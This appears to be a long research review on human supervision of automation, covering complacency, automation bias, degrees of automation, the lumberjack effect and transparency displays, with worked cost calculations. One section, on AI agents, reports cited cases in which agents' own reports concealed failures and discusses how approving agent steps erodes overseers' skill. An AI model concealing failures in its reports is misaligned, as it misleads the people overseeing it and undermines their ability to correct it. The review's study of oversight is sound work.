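The 1992 report by Parasuraman and colleagues gives more detail on an earlier run of this design, with 24 adults. In each ten-minute block, a pointer on one of four gauges drifted away from its normal position 16 times. Usually the automated routine detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected it within four seconds. When the routine missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. For half the participants, the routine caught the same number of faults in every block,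 either 14 or 9. For the other half, it alternated between 14 and 9 from one block to the next. All the participants knew that the routine was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

In the 1993 experiment, after about 20 minutes, people whose automated routine had constant reliability were much worse at catching its failures than people whose routine varied in reliability. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey later gave the average detection rates as 33% with constant reliability and 82% with varying reliability. The earlier run showed the same pattern. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in each of the 11 blocks that followed. In the last two blocks, the researchers switched the routine off. The constant-reliability group improved but still caught fewer faults than the other group.

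Participants whose automated routine missed seven faults in every block were no better at catching them than those whose routine missed two. Constant reliability seems to have mattered more than the failure rate, at least between these two rates. Competing tasks also mattered. Parasuraman and colleagues found that people who had only the gauges to watch caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the routine's reliability varied.

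Both failure rates were far too high for a control room. Parasuraman and his co-workers suspected that complacency would also be a problem with automation at least 99% reliable, but did not test this. An operator whose aid fails once a year also has hardly any variation to notice.

Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, propose an AI system that handles most cybersecurity alerts on a submarine but regularly sends a few to the sailor on watch for compulsory review. They want this artificial variation to keep the sailor from settling into the routine of a constantly reliable system. They have no data yet, and we can't tell from the 1990s experiments whether it would work, because those experiments varied how often the automation failed rather than how often the operator had to look.

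### When skipping a check makes sense

Neville Moray, who studied how people monitor complex systems, objected to calling such operators complacent. An operator can look at only one gauge at a time, so even someone who divides attention perfectly will miss some failures, and missed failures alone don't prove complacency. Moray argued that a researcher has to work out how often a well-informed operator should check, then show that the real operator checks less often.

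A hypothetical calculation illustrates his point. Suppose that checking one recommendation takes the grid operator 1 unit of effort and that missing a failure does harm equivalent to 200 units. If the aid fails once in 50 cases, each check prevents 200/50 = 4 units of harm on average, so checking is worthwhile. If the aid fails once in 1,000 cases, each check prevents only 0.2 units of harm on average, a fifth of the effort it takes. The break-even point is one failure in 200 cases. With the more reliable aid, an operator who never checks will miss every failure but will still have made the right choice on these figures. Anyone who investigates one of those failures will be tempted to call her complacent.

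The conclusion depends on the operator knowing the aid's failure rate. To be 95% confident that the aid fails less than once in 200 cases, she needs about 600 consecutive checked cases without a failure, because 0.995⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. At 20 recommendations a shift, that takes 30 shifts. If she then stops checking and a software update raises the rate to one in 50, she won't find out until a failure causes damage.

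An average failure rate can also hide a small group of cases in which an aid is much less reliable. Suppose an aid fails once in 1,000 recommendations overall, but once in 50 when someone has just switched a breaker by hand. If one recommendation in 50 follows a manual switch, those recommendations account for 40% of all failures. An operator who checked only those could catch that 40% with 2% of the effort of checking every recommendation. Telling operators when to check is more useful than telling them to be vigilant.

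The calculation also counts only the errors that a check catches. Each check updates her picture of the grid, which will help if she has to take over later. If that benefit is worth more than 0.8 per check, she should check even the aid that fails once in 1,000 cases. Operators have little reason to count this benefit on an ordinary day, and I suspect few managers count it.

Moray's objection applies to the gauge experiment because the researchers set no penalty for missing a fault and told people to focus on tracking and fuel. Strictly, the low detection rate shows that people checked less under constant reliability, but doesn't establish whether they checked too little. However, the 1992 run offers some evidence against a purely rational explanation. The group with varying reliability caught many more failures without doing significantly worse at tracking, so the other group could probably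 have checked more without tracking much worse.

The same reasoning explains why people ignore alarms. Conklin and colleagues cite an industry survey in which security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds, and reported that 83% were false. Analysts learn to ignore whole classes of alert that usually have a harmless explanation. This is reasonable given their experience, but it means they can miss a real threat.

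### Attention and automation bias

Complacency concerns how often people check an aid, while automation bias is the tendency to follow its wrong advice or to miss a problem because the aid did not report it. The officers of the Royal Majesty showed both forms of automation bias when they steered by a false map and took the silence of the position alarm as evidence that nothing was wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students do a simulated flight task with or without an aid that prompted them when something needed attention. Students with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while students without an aid responded to 97% of the same events. When the aid gave wrong advice, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though correct gauges were available.

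In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey proposed a common explanation for complacency and bias. A busy operator shifts attention from the work that the aid handles to the work that nobody else will do. Usually nothing goes wrong, which strengthens the habit. Attention can also fail when people are looking at the right information. Some people look at data that contradict an aid's advice and follow the advice anyway. Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors among both experts and beginners, and concluded that simple practice or instructions would not prevent them.

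This account makes the charge of complacency more precise. Parasuraman and Manzey describe an operator who has drifted into a habit that may or may not match the consequences and failure rates that Moray's ideal operator weighs. The account also gives a reason not to rely on logs alone, since a log can show that someone opened a page but not that she took it in. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to "loss of awareness" also applies here when the missed failure is the only evidence of inattention.

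### Drivers who supervise their cars

Studies of partially automated cars provide evidence from a much larger group of operators. These cars steer and control their own speed in some conditions, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combines 41 studies that compared this kind of driving with manual driving, with 1,482 participants in total. Nineteen of the studies took place on real roads and 22 in simulators.

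Drivers were more likely to look away from the road ahead and do other things, such as texting, when the automation was on. Vasta and Biondi excluded studies that gave drivers a side task only when the automation was on, so assigned tasks do not explain the difference.

Individual studies disagree, though. Some found fewer glances at the road and more at the touchscreen. Gaspar and Carney found slightly longer glances at the touchscreen but no increase in the total time drivers spent looking away. Goncalves and colleagues found that drivers concentrated their gaze on the road equally in both modes.

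The combined studies showed no significant difference in mental workload between supervising a car and driving it, although many people assume that supervising is easier. Stapel and colleagues found that drivers reported less workload with the automation, while Kim and colleagues found more, which they attributed to the strain of supervising the system for a long time. Real effects in opposite directions could therefore have cancelled out in the combined result. The studies also measured workload in different ways, including questionnaires, heart rate, brain activity and reaction times, and these measures often disagree. Drivers may also use whatever capacity the automation frees for their phones, which would leave their total workload about the same.

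The glances are good evidence that drivers check less, but they don't measure awareness, and a driver on an empty motorway may glance away safely. Vasta and Biondi left out studies that dealt only with taking over control, so their results don't show whether the drivers who looked away most responded worst to a failure. Under Moray's argument, these drivers have less excuse for checking less than the grid operator does, because a missed failure at motorway speed can kill someone. Looking away makes sense only if failures are extremely rare or the driver can tell when one is likely.

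### Does supervising AI agents make people worse at it?

AI agents are programs that use a language model to carry out a task in many steps, such as writing and testing software. Their users often have to approve the steps. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that this work weakens the abilities it requires.

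Mitchell and colleagues point out that nobody can list in advance everything an agent might do, so testing it before release cannot replace supervising it while it runs. The supervisor is usually the user, who also has a job to finish. The agent produces plans, commands and text faster than anyone can review them, and it keeps asking for permission, so users start to approve without reading. They then get less practice in judging the agent's work and become less able to judge it when it matters. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers who train models on feedback from such users could reinforce the problem.

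Their article is a position paper with no new measurements, and the evidence they cite supports some steps much better than others. Researchers have observed the shortcuts in experienced software developers supervising coding agents, who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. In other studies, users took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. Some developers have also described losing interest as they approved one request after another. These findings are evidence that people supervise AI systems poorly, but they don't show that people once did it better, which is what "degrades" means.

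Mitchell and colleagues base their case for a decline in awareness partly on studies of other activities. One early study found reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Those people were not supervising an agent, and reduced connectivity during an assisted task does not necessarily mean that they lost any ability. Other work they cite concerns the loss of professional skill, which takes months or years and differs from losing track of what an agent is currently doing. The claim that supervisors lose situation awareness as they become passive comes from older research on automation.

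The older findings on passive processing probably apply to AI agents too, because a person who approves an agent's plan has not had to devise one, much like the participants who approved the expert system's choices. The feedback problem may well be worse with agents. People in the gauge experiment could see all four gauges on one screen, whereas an agent's work is spread over long records and several programs. Mitchell and colleagues also cite cases in which agents' own reports concealed failures.

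It is less certain that AI agents will make users complacent. In the gauge experiment, constant reliability made operators complacent, whereas AI agents are often good at one task and poor at a similar one. Seeing this unevenness might keep users alert, but if the failures stay hidden in work that looks finished, the agent will seem constantly reliable. Some of what looks like fatigue may also be sensible. A user who approves fifty requests to read a file without checking them loses little, provided he or she still checks the request to delete one.

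Researchers could test the central claim directly by planting known errors in an agent's work and counting how many its supervisors catch in the first week and again after three months. They would need a comparison group who did the same work without an agent, because performance can change over three months for other reasons. They would also need to ask the supervisors what the agent was doing and what it would do next, because a supervisor who catches fewer errors may have lost track of the work or decided that checking was no longer worth the effort.

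## Deciding which part of the work the aid should do

A grid company could buy software that only flags a heavily loaded line, or software that opens the breaker by itself. Automatic switching would save the operator more work on an ordinary day, but it would also leave her less to work out for herself, so she might understand the state of the grid less well when the software fails. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to find out how quickly operators lose situation awareness as an aid does more, and whether some ways of dividing the work avoid that loss.

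### Stages and degrees of automation

In 2000 Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens proposed describing these choices by dividing the work into four stages: gathering information, interpreting it, choosing an action and carrying it out. An aid can do a little of the work or nearly all of it at any stage. The table applies this idea to a hospital aid for patients who may have a serious infection.

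| Stage | Low level of automation | High level of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering | Shows all the patient's readings and highlights abnormal ones | Shows only the readings it selects |
| Interpreting | Lists several diagnoses that fit | Gives one diagnosis |
| Choosing | Lists several suitable treatments | Recommends one drug and dose |
| Acting | Starts the infusion pump if the doctor confirms | Starts the pump without asking |

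The levels of automation at different stages are largely independent. A hospital could fully automate diagnosis and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor, or have the doctor diagnose and let software choose the treatment.

Stage and level together determine the degree of automation (DOA). An aid has a higher degree if it does more at the same stage, reaches a later stage, or both. This ranks aids without measuring how far apart they are, and some pairs can't be ranked at all. Suppose one aid gives a single diagnosis and no treatments, while another lists several possible diagnoses and several treatments. The first does more of the interpreting, but the second reaches a later stage, and there is no agreed way to say which is more automated. A buyer who hears that a product is "more automated" therefore needs to know at which stage.

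### The lumberjack effect

Wickens and colleagues predicted that a higher degree of automation would improve results and reduce workload while the aid worked, but make results worse when it failed. They called this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. A presentation on the National Academies website links the effect to lost awareness, since people look less at a process that automation is handling.

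In 2014 Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues tested the prediction by combining 18 experiments, each of which had compared at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported how large their effects were, so Onnasch and colleagues worked with ranks. They ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation and again by result, and gave two conditions the same rank if their results did not differ significantly. Then they calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between rankings. If there are no ties,

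τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

τ is 1 if performance improves at each step from one aid to the next, and −1 if it gets worse at each step. The table gives the average τ across experiments, with the published one-tailed p-values.

| Measure | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the aid worked | 16 | .509 | .0005 |
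| Performance after a return to manual control | 9 | −.337 | .031 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −.242 | .056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 | .049 |

The evidence for a benefit in routine work is convincing. The fall in performance after a breakdown is reasonably well supported, though only nine experiments measured it. The workload figure is weaker than it looks, because the published test statistic (t = −1.284) gives a p-value of about .11.

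The result for situation awareness (SA) is fragile. Its test statistic, −1.809 with ten degrees of freedom, gives a one-tailed p of almost exactly .05, and a two-tailed test would double that. In five experiments, awareness fell as the degree of automation increased. It showed no relation to automation in four and rose in two. One of the five was an unpublished manuscript with a correlation of −1. Without it, the average correlation shrinks to −.22 and p rises to about .10. Onnasch and colleagues advised caution about this result because they had so few studies.

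They also combined very different measures under the heading of SA. Some experiments used direct measures such as SAGAT, and the criteria also allowed self-ratings such as SART. Other experiments counted errors, such as following an aid's wrong advice, as indirect evidence of poor awareness, which is the circular reasoning that Dekker and Hollnagel objected to. Because the method uses only ranks, a designer cannot use the average of −.294 to estimate how much awareness an operator would lose.

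### Where the cost begins

Onnasch and colleagues looked for a point at which the drawbacks of automation increase sharply, and placed it between interpreting information and choosing an action. In the six experiments that compared aids on either side of that boundary, the degree of automation had an average correlation of .68 with routine performance and −.90 with performance after a breakdown. They suggested that people who still choose the action themselves stay more aware of the situation. They advised keeping operators involved in choosing and carrying out actions wherever taking over by hand is a serious concern.

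The −.90 rests on less evidence than it seems to. The published table suggests that only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and both came from Dietrich Manzey's laboratory in Berlin. In one of them, the drop in performance also appeared at a later stage than the boundary would predict.

In that experiment, reported in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 56 engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When a valve leaked or a sensor failed, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. One group worked without an aid. For a second group an aid gave a diagnosis, for a third it also listed the necessary actions, and for a fourth it carried them out once the student agreed. All three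 aids improved performance. When the students had to go back to working unaided, only those whose aid had carried out the actions did worse. The aid that listed actions was already past the proposed boundary, yet the students who had used it did not do worse.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* supports the same conclusion. Endsley and David Kaber had 30 people do a simulated control task at various levels of automation, with several failures. People recovered worse from a failure if the automation had been carrying out the actions. Their SA was higher and their workload lower when it had been choosing among the options, although the boundary account predicts that they would lose awareness in that case.

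The evidence for separating aids that inform from aids that recommend is stronger when the aid stays on and gives bad advice. Sarter and Schroeder tested pilots in simulated icing, where the right response depends on whether ice has formed on the wings or the tail. One aid told the pilots where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were right, but when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid. Pilots often followed the aid even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and the harm was greater with the aid that recommended a response. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman similarly found that wrong advice in military command decisions did the most damage when the aid named a single best choice.

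Some experiments don't fit even this narrower claim. Manzey and colleagues found that students checked too little and followed wrong diagnoses about as much with all three aids. Lorenz and colleagues, using an earlier version of the life-support task, found that people coped better with a complete breakdown if the aid had acted on its own unless they stopped it. Those people had spent more time checking its diagnoses, perhaps because they had only a fixed time to object. Strong practice effects and differences in time pressure make that result hard to interpret.

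The choice of aid should therefore depend on how it is likely to fail. If the main danger is a plausible but wrong recommendation, there is a good case for an aid that interprets information but doesn't recommend what to do. If the main danger is a sudden shutdown, it seems to matter more that operators still carry out the actions themselves.

### A recommending aid in a chemical plant

Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, tested an AI aid that recommends actions. Their 48 participants, mostly students, ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. Twenty-three worked from on-screen procedures alone, and 25 also had the aid.

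In the first scenario, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into a methanol tank fails. The pressure drops, and the tank could eventually collapse. The aid uses a probabilistic model of the tank to predict the pressure minute by minute for the next ten minutes. It weights the possible outcomes of each action by their probability and recommends the action with the best expected result. Here it recommends switching the valve to manual and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second program, trained by trial and error, narrows this to 5.6. If that program gives a figure outside the recommended range, the aid discards it.

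People with the aid reacted much faster in the first two scenarios. In the first, they took an average of 107 seconds to switch the valve to manual, against 276 seconds for people without the aid. In the second, where the main nitrogen supply failed, the averages were 63 and 267 seconds. In the third and hardest, where the reactor could overheat, they were 117 and 190 seconds, but the difference was not significant. After switching to manual, people still had to set the valve correctly. In the first scenario, people with the aid took 259 seconds to set it correctly and the others took 339, a difference that chance could explain.

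The aid reduced frustration, but overall workload and SART awareness scores did not differ significantly between the two groups. The SPAM index, however, was significantly lower with the aid, and Mietkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the aid had improved performance but reduced awareness.

How far that conclusion holds depends on how the researchers scored SPAM. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces*, a companion paper by Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), reports that the researchers asked each participant three questions, usually in the 6th, 8th and 12th minutes, and rated the spoken answers from 1 to 5 instead of timing them.

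The two groups also answered different questions. People without the aid were asked which of two alarms they should check first and why the low-pressure alarm had gone off, while people with the aid were asked what the aid was about, what it had suggested and whether that was clear. So a lower score on the questions about the aid doesn't show a poorer understanding of the plant.

Everyone answered the same last question, about what would now change in the plant and why. If the labels in the two papers correspond, as they appear to, scores on this question also fell significantly. This is the best evidence in the experiment of a real loss, at level 3 (projection). But the raters presumably knew who had the aid and could have unintentionally marked those answers more harshly.

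The experiment also did not test the consequences of the lost awareness, because the aid never failed. In the second and third scenarios, its first recommendation did not solve the problem and a new one replaced it, as the designers had planned. Operators never had to manage without the aid or notice that it had gone wrong. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that operators use such an aid when time is short and work through the ordinary procedures when it is not. That seems sensible, but it's hard to say how much speed is worth giving up to preserve awareness when nobody has measured the consequences of losing it.

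### Licensed nuclear operators

Most of the evidence comes from students. Only three of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used experts. Onnasch and colleagues saw no sign that experts differed from students, but three experiments are too few to rule out a difference.

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning had long doubted that the results would carry over to real control rooms. In *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), they presented "four studies on the road to disillusionment". In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they asked why design advice remained tied to a model with such questionable predictive value.

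In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed operating crews in a simulator of an entire nuclear plant. The crews ran test procedures on the system that relieves excess pressure, either by hand or with a computerised procedure system at one of three degrees of automation. SA rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack model predicts. They found no effect on workload or on how well the crews handled a failure, and concluded that the model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

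Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues raised five objections in their 2020 reply, *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

Their most important objection is that the experiment tested a failure in the plant, where a valve failed to close while the procedure system kept working. The lumberjack effect is about failures of the aid, such as a procedure system that shuts down or gives the crew a wrong step. A working aid might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, and a more automated one might help more. This objection is persuasive and is enough on its own to show that the experiment did not test the central prediction about failures.

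They also objected to the measure of SA, in which operators judged how important various plant parameters were in the current situation. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open, so the questions may have tested the mental model as much as the situation model. But general knowledge of the plant should not vary with the degree of automation, so the measure probably captured some of the situation model. Perhaps the more automated procedures drew operators' attention to the parameters that mattered.

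As the lumberjack model predicts, crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems in their own ratings at higher degrees of automation. Wickens and colleagues thought Jamieson and Skraaning had dismissed these reports too easily. The ratings deserve some weight because licensed operators know their work, but people are poor judges of their own awareness. The operators may also have been reporting what they expected automation to do to them.

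The fourth objection was that the sample was small, with eight crews in each condition. If the same eight crews worked at every degree, a comparison between two degrees would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.2 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The study could easily have missed a moderate effect on failure performance. However, a small sample does not explain why SA rose.

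Finally, Jamieson and Skraaning could not fully test the trade-off because they did not measure routine performance, which is one side of it.

Even with these points, Wickens and colleagues called it an open question whether the lumberjack effect occurs in real control rooms, which is fair. Jamieson and Skraaning showed that higher automation need not reduce every kind of awareness among professionals, a useful check on a meta-analysis whose own result for SA was marginal.

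### What counts as a failure

The argument about the stuck valve grew into one about what counts as an automation failure. In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2024) argued that researchers had defined failure either too narrowly or too broadly, without clear reasons for their choice. They used three aviation events to challenge the narrow definition. They also proposed a classification that includes both simple losses of function and cases in which every component works as designed but the combination goes wrong.

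The Royal Majesty shows why the definition of automation failure matters. Its receiver and autopilot both worked as their makers intended, so under a definition limited to breakdowns of the autopilot, there was no automation failure, even though the officers had lost the support they were depending on.

Endsley (2024) called the criticism of the lumberjack effect unsupported and pointed to well-documented accidents in which operators were out of the loop. Those accidents are good evidence that the problem exists outside the laboratory, but weaker evidence that it grows with the degree of automation, because accident reports rarely describe a comparable crew with a less capable aid.

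Others questioned the term "automation failure" itself. *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (Chiou, 2024) discussed the limits of the concept when people define the system more broadly. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (Mumaw, 2024) attributed the problem to information missing from cockpit displays, which concerns the display's designer as much as whoever divides the work.

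The dispute did expose a gap in the research. Kanaan and Donmez classified the failures staged in driving automation experiments and found only two experiments in which the fault lay in how the parts of the system worked together. Most experiments staged the same few kinds of takeover. To settle the original question, researchers would have to give licensed crews the same aid at several degrees of automation, ask them about the current state of the plant, and then make the aid itself fail, sometimes by shutting down and sometimes by giving bad advice.

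### Changing the division during the work

Adaptive automation changes the division of work between the operator and the aid during operation. The grid aid might take over routine switching when the operator is busy and hand it back when things are quiet. These changes could depend on a timetable, a measure of her workload, an event on the grid or her own request. This is attractive because she would get help when she needed it and still practice routine switching.

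The obvious fixed alternative, having person and software share each task, can go badly. Endsley and Kaber found that people did significantly worse when they and the computer drew up the options together than when either did it alone, so a designer can't assume that sharing a task will combine the strengths of both.

In 2004 Kaber and Endsley varied both the level of automation and the share of time it was on. The level mainly determined people's SA and their performance on the main task, while the share of time mainly determined their reported workload and their performance on a second task. People did better on the second task when the main task was automated for more of the time. Intermediate levels of automation gave higher SA but not better performance.

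These results suggest that adaptive automation is better at managing workload than at protecting awareness. Switching an aid on and off does not make up for giving it the wrong part of the work. The operator also has to keep track of whether she or the aid is responsible for the breakers, and if the software controls the switching, it may return the work just as she has turned to something else.

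### Putting numbers on the choice

Although this research can't determine which aid a company should buy, a simple calculation shows what the decision depends on. Suppose the grid company is comparing two aids for dealing with overloaded lines, one that interprets the readings and leaves the choice to the operator, and one that chooses a breaker and opens it. With the interpreting aid, each overload costs the company an average of $10,000 if the aid works and $100,000 if it fails. The acting aid is quicker, so an overload costs only $6,000 when it works. When it fails, the overload costs $1 million because the operator takes longer to understand what has happened.

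If both aids fail in a proportion p of overloads, the expected cost of each overload is

interpreting aid: 10(1 − p) + 100p = 10 + 90p

acting aid: 6(1 − p) + 1,000p = 6 + 994p.

The two losses are equal when 904p = 4, or one failure in 226 overloads. If the aids fail once in 1,000 overloads, the acting aid has the smaller loss, at about 7.0 against 10.1. If they fail once in 100, it has the larger loss, at 15.9 against 10.9.

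The company will have trouble finding out whether it is above or below the threshold. By the same calculation as for the operator's checks, it would need about 675 overloads in a row without a failure, which would take six and a half years at two overloads a week.

The figure of 1,000 is the hardest to defend, because it depends on how well operators cope when the acting aid fails. If regular drills reduced it to 400, the break-even point would move to one failure in 76, and the acting aid would be the better choice over a much wider range of failure rates. The figures are also averages, so a company that could not survive a single loss of 1,000 should give that loss more weight than the calculation does.

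Failure rates also vary with the situation. If the aids fail once in 50 cases after someone has switched a breaker by hand, as in the earlier example, an overload after manual switching would cost 25.9 with the acting aid and 11.8 with the interpreting one. The company could therefore let the aid act in most conditions but only interpret after any manual switching. This is a form of adaptive automation, but its trigger is an event the operator can see, so she can predict when she will have to control the breakers.

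## Designing displays that keep the operator informed

After deciding what its aid should do, the grid company must decide what to show the operator. The recommendation to open the Northfield breaker could appear as one line of text, or with the loads and forecasts it is based on. A good display might restore some of the awareness the operator loses by doing less of the work, and the company could then keep a more capable aid.

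### Showing the state of the system

The operator needs to follow the grid whether or not she has an aid. Suppose Line 7 is carrying 752 amperes and its limit is 800. The current is rising by 2 amperes a minute. The limit is falling by 1 ampere a minute because the air is warming and lines lose heat more slowly in hot air. On a screen that lists only the present readings, nothing looks urgent. To find out how long she has before the current reaches the limit, she must remember earlier readings and work out 48/(2 + 1) = 16 minutes. If she overlooks the falling limit, she will calculate 24 minutes instead.

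A display can do this arithmetic for the operator. A bar showing the 48 amperes left on Line 7 combines two readings into the quantity she needs, which supports level 2 (understanding). A graph of the last half-hour, extended to the point where the current meets the limit, supports level 3 (projection). She still needs the original readings for level 1 (perception), because a bar calculated from a stuck sensor looks the same as a correct one. The extended graph assumes that the present trend will continue. If a large factory shuts at 16:15, the line may never reach its limit, so the graph should show a range of outcomes.

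Jens Rasmussen and Kim Vicente applied their analysis of physical limits to display design. They called the approach ecological interface design, after James Gibson's ecological psychology, which studied perception in real surroundings. The designer draws the system's limits on the screen so that operators can see when the system is approaching or breaking one. For the grid, one bar could show generation and another demand plus losses, with a line joining their tops. The line is level when the two match and tilts when generation falls short. In the earlier solar farm example, the line would tilt as soon as the farms' output fell, even though nobody had written an alarm for it. A map of the spare capacity on each power line would then help the operator see where replacement power could flow. Such displays mainly support levels 2 and 3 of situation awareness.

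*Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control* (Burns, Skraaning and colleagues, 2008) compared ecological displays with two other kinds in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant. Licensed operators using the ecological displays had better situation awareness (SA) in scenarios that no procedure covered, mainly while they were detecting the problem. The displays gave no clear advantage when a procedure existed. This is roughly what Rasmussen and Vicente's theory predicts, but it makes the displays hard to justify to a manager, who has to pay for a thorough analysis of the system to get a benefit that appears only in unusual situations.

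### Showing what the aid is doing

*Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) recounts how Boeing took the opposite approach with part of the 737 MAX. Flight-control software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was pointing up too steeply. Boeing meant the software to work unnoticed, and the crew manual did not mention it. On two flights, in 2018 and 2019, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, and the pilots struggled against a system they had no means of understanding. Both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

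Hiding automation from the operator is sometimes reasonable. Skraaning and colleagues point out that electronic stability control in cars corrects skids silently and saves thousands of lives a year. Drivers don't have to take over from it, whereas Boeing relied on pilots to step in if MCAS went wrong. An operator who may have to correct an aid or take over from it needs to see what it is doing.

Researchers use "transparency" to mean showing the operator, during the work, what the aid is doing, why, its level of confidence and what it will do next. Explanations usually come afterwards and build lasting knowledge of the aid. Many experiments on transparency use the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. The model applies Endsley's three levels of awareness to the aid. The table shows the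 Northfield recommendation at each level. A display at level 3 also includes everything from levels 1 and 2.

| Level of transparency | What the display adds |
|---|---|
| 1: what the aid is doing | Open the Northfield breaker to relieve Line 7. Advice only. Measurements from 16:05. |
| 2: why | Line 7 is at 94% of its limit and Line 9 at 70%. The calculation assumes that the Eastgate breaker is closed. |
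| 3: what it expects, and how sure it is | After switching, both lines would be at about 83%. Without switching, Line 7 would reach its limit in 12 to 22 minutes. Confidence: 95%. |

Suppose the Eastgate breaker is open, as in the earlier faulty-sensor example. At level 1, the operator has no reason to doubt the recommendation. At level 2, she can see that the recommendation depends on a false assumption if she knows a technician opened the breaker. Level 3 may make her less suspicious again, because the 95% rests on the same assumption.

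A single confidence figure also doesn't show the source of the uncertainty. The National Academies report describes four kinds of uncertainty that matter to an operator: in the data, their interpretation, the forecast, and whether the chosen action will work. An operator needs a new reading if the measurements are old but may need a more cautious action if the forecast is uncertain, and she can't tell from "95%" which of these she needs.

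### Testing the transparency model

*Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado et al., 2016) tested the model on people directing uncrewed vehicles. For every mission, software recommended a first-choice and a second-choice plan. Each participant used displays at all three levels of transparency. The researchers counted how often participants accepted the software's advice when it was right and rejected it when it was wrong.

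Adding the reasons increased correct acceptance by 11% and correct rejection by 12%. Adding uncertainty increased correct acceptance by only another 2% but correct rejection by another 14%, so in this experiment information about uncertainty mostly helped operators reject bad advice. Reported workload did not rise.

Mercado and colleagues reported no measure of SA, so the better decisions they found don't show that people understood the situation better. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of showing uncertainty, because people saw it only together with the reasons. Skraaning and colleagues found that designers had interpreted the model's levels differently from one experiment to the next, sometimes placing the same information at different levels. They concluded that the evidence did not yet validate the model, and that the model's effects on SA were sparse and weak.

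Operators may also dislike information that helps them. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), an evaluation of a similar interface, found that performance increased with transparency, but usability seemed to fall when the display showed uncertainty. In *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017), adding uncertainty information did not increase trust further. A company that chose a display based on operators' preferences could easily remove the part that helps them catch errors.

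The broadest review of the evidence, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022), covers 17 experiments. Of the nine that measured SA, some found that transparency improved it and others found no effect, but none found that it made SA worse. Only two experiments found higher workload. In one, people looked at the display for longer, and in the other, the increase seems to have come from reading more text.

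The results depended on the operator's job. When people had to accept or reject proposals, transparency generally helped them choose correctly without increasing their workload, though some took longer to decide. Transparency also tended to help people who supervised automation and stepped in when necessary. In two studies of uncrewed aircraft, for instance, SA improved when the display showed the aircraft's past, present and projected flight path. The results were unclear for people who only monitored the automation.

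Van de Merwe and colleagues could not calculate an average effect because many of the experiments reported too few statistics. Twelve of the 17 experiments used people with no professional experience of the task, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The choice of SA measure also affected the results. In an experiment on planning helicopter missions, SAGAT detected an improvement and SART did not.

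Later work with professionals is encouraging. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 ship navigators interpret information from an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected SA and task performance in this setting but not workload, and recommends transparency as a step towards safe supervision.

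### Transparency in a nuclear control room

In *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, Skraaning and Jamieson (2019) report three experiments with licensed crews in a simulator of a complete nuclear plant. In the first two, they made it easier to follow the plant's small automatic devices, such as controllers and the interlocks that block unsafe actions. The screens showed automatic activity next to the component concerned, and the system also announced some of it aloud.

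Crews with the transparent displays responded faster to problems, noticed more deviations, achieved more of their goals and reported lower workload. Their self-rated situation awareness (SART) did not change in the first experiment, where the feedback identified the failed equipment but not the cause. In the second, it improved when the spoken feedback also included the cause. The performance results are stronger evidence than these self-ratings.

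The third experiment tested software that ran plant procedures by itself during a cold start-up. Extra displays showed the crew which step it was carrying out, what it had done and any alerts. This time the displays did not improve SA, workload or task success, and crews that had them were worse at detecting plant deviations and checking information.

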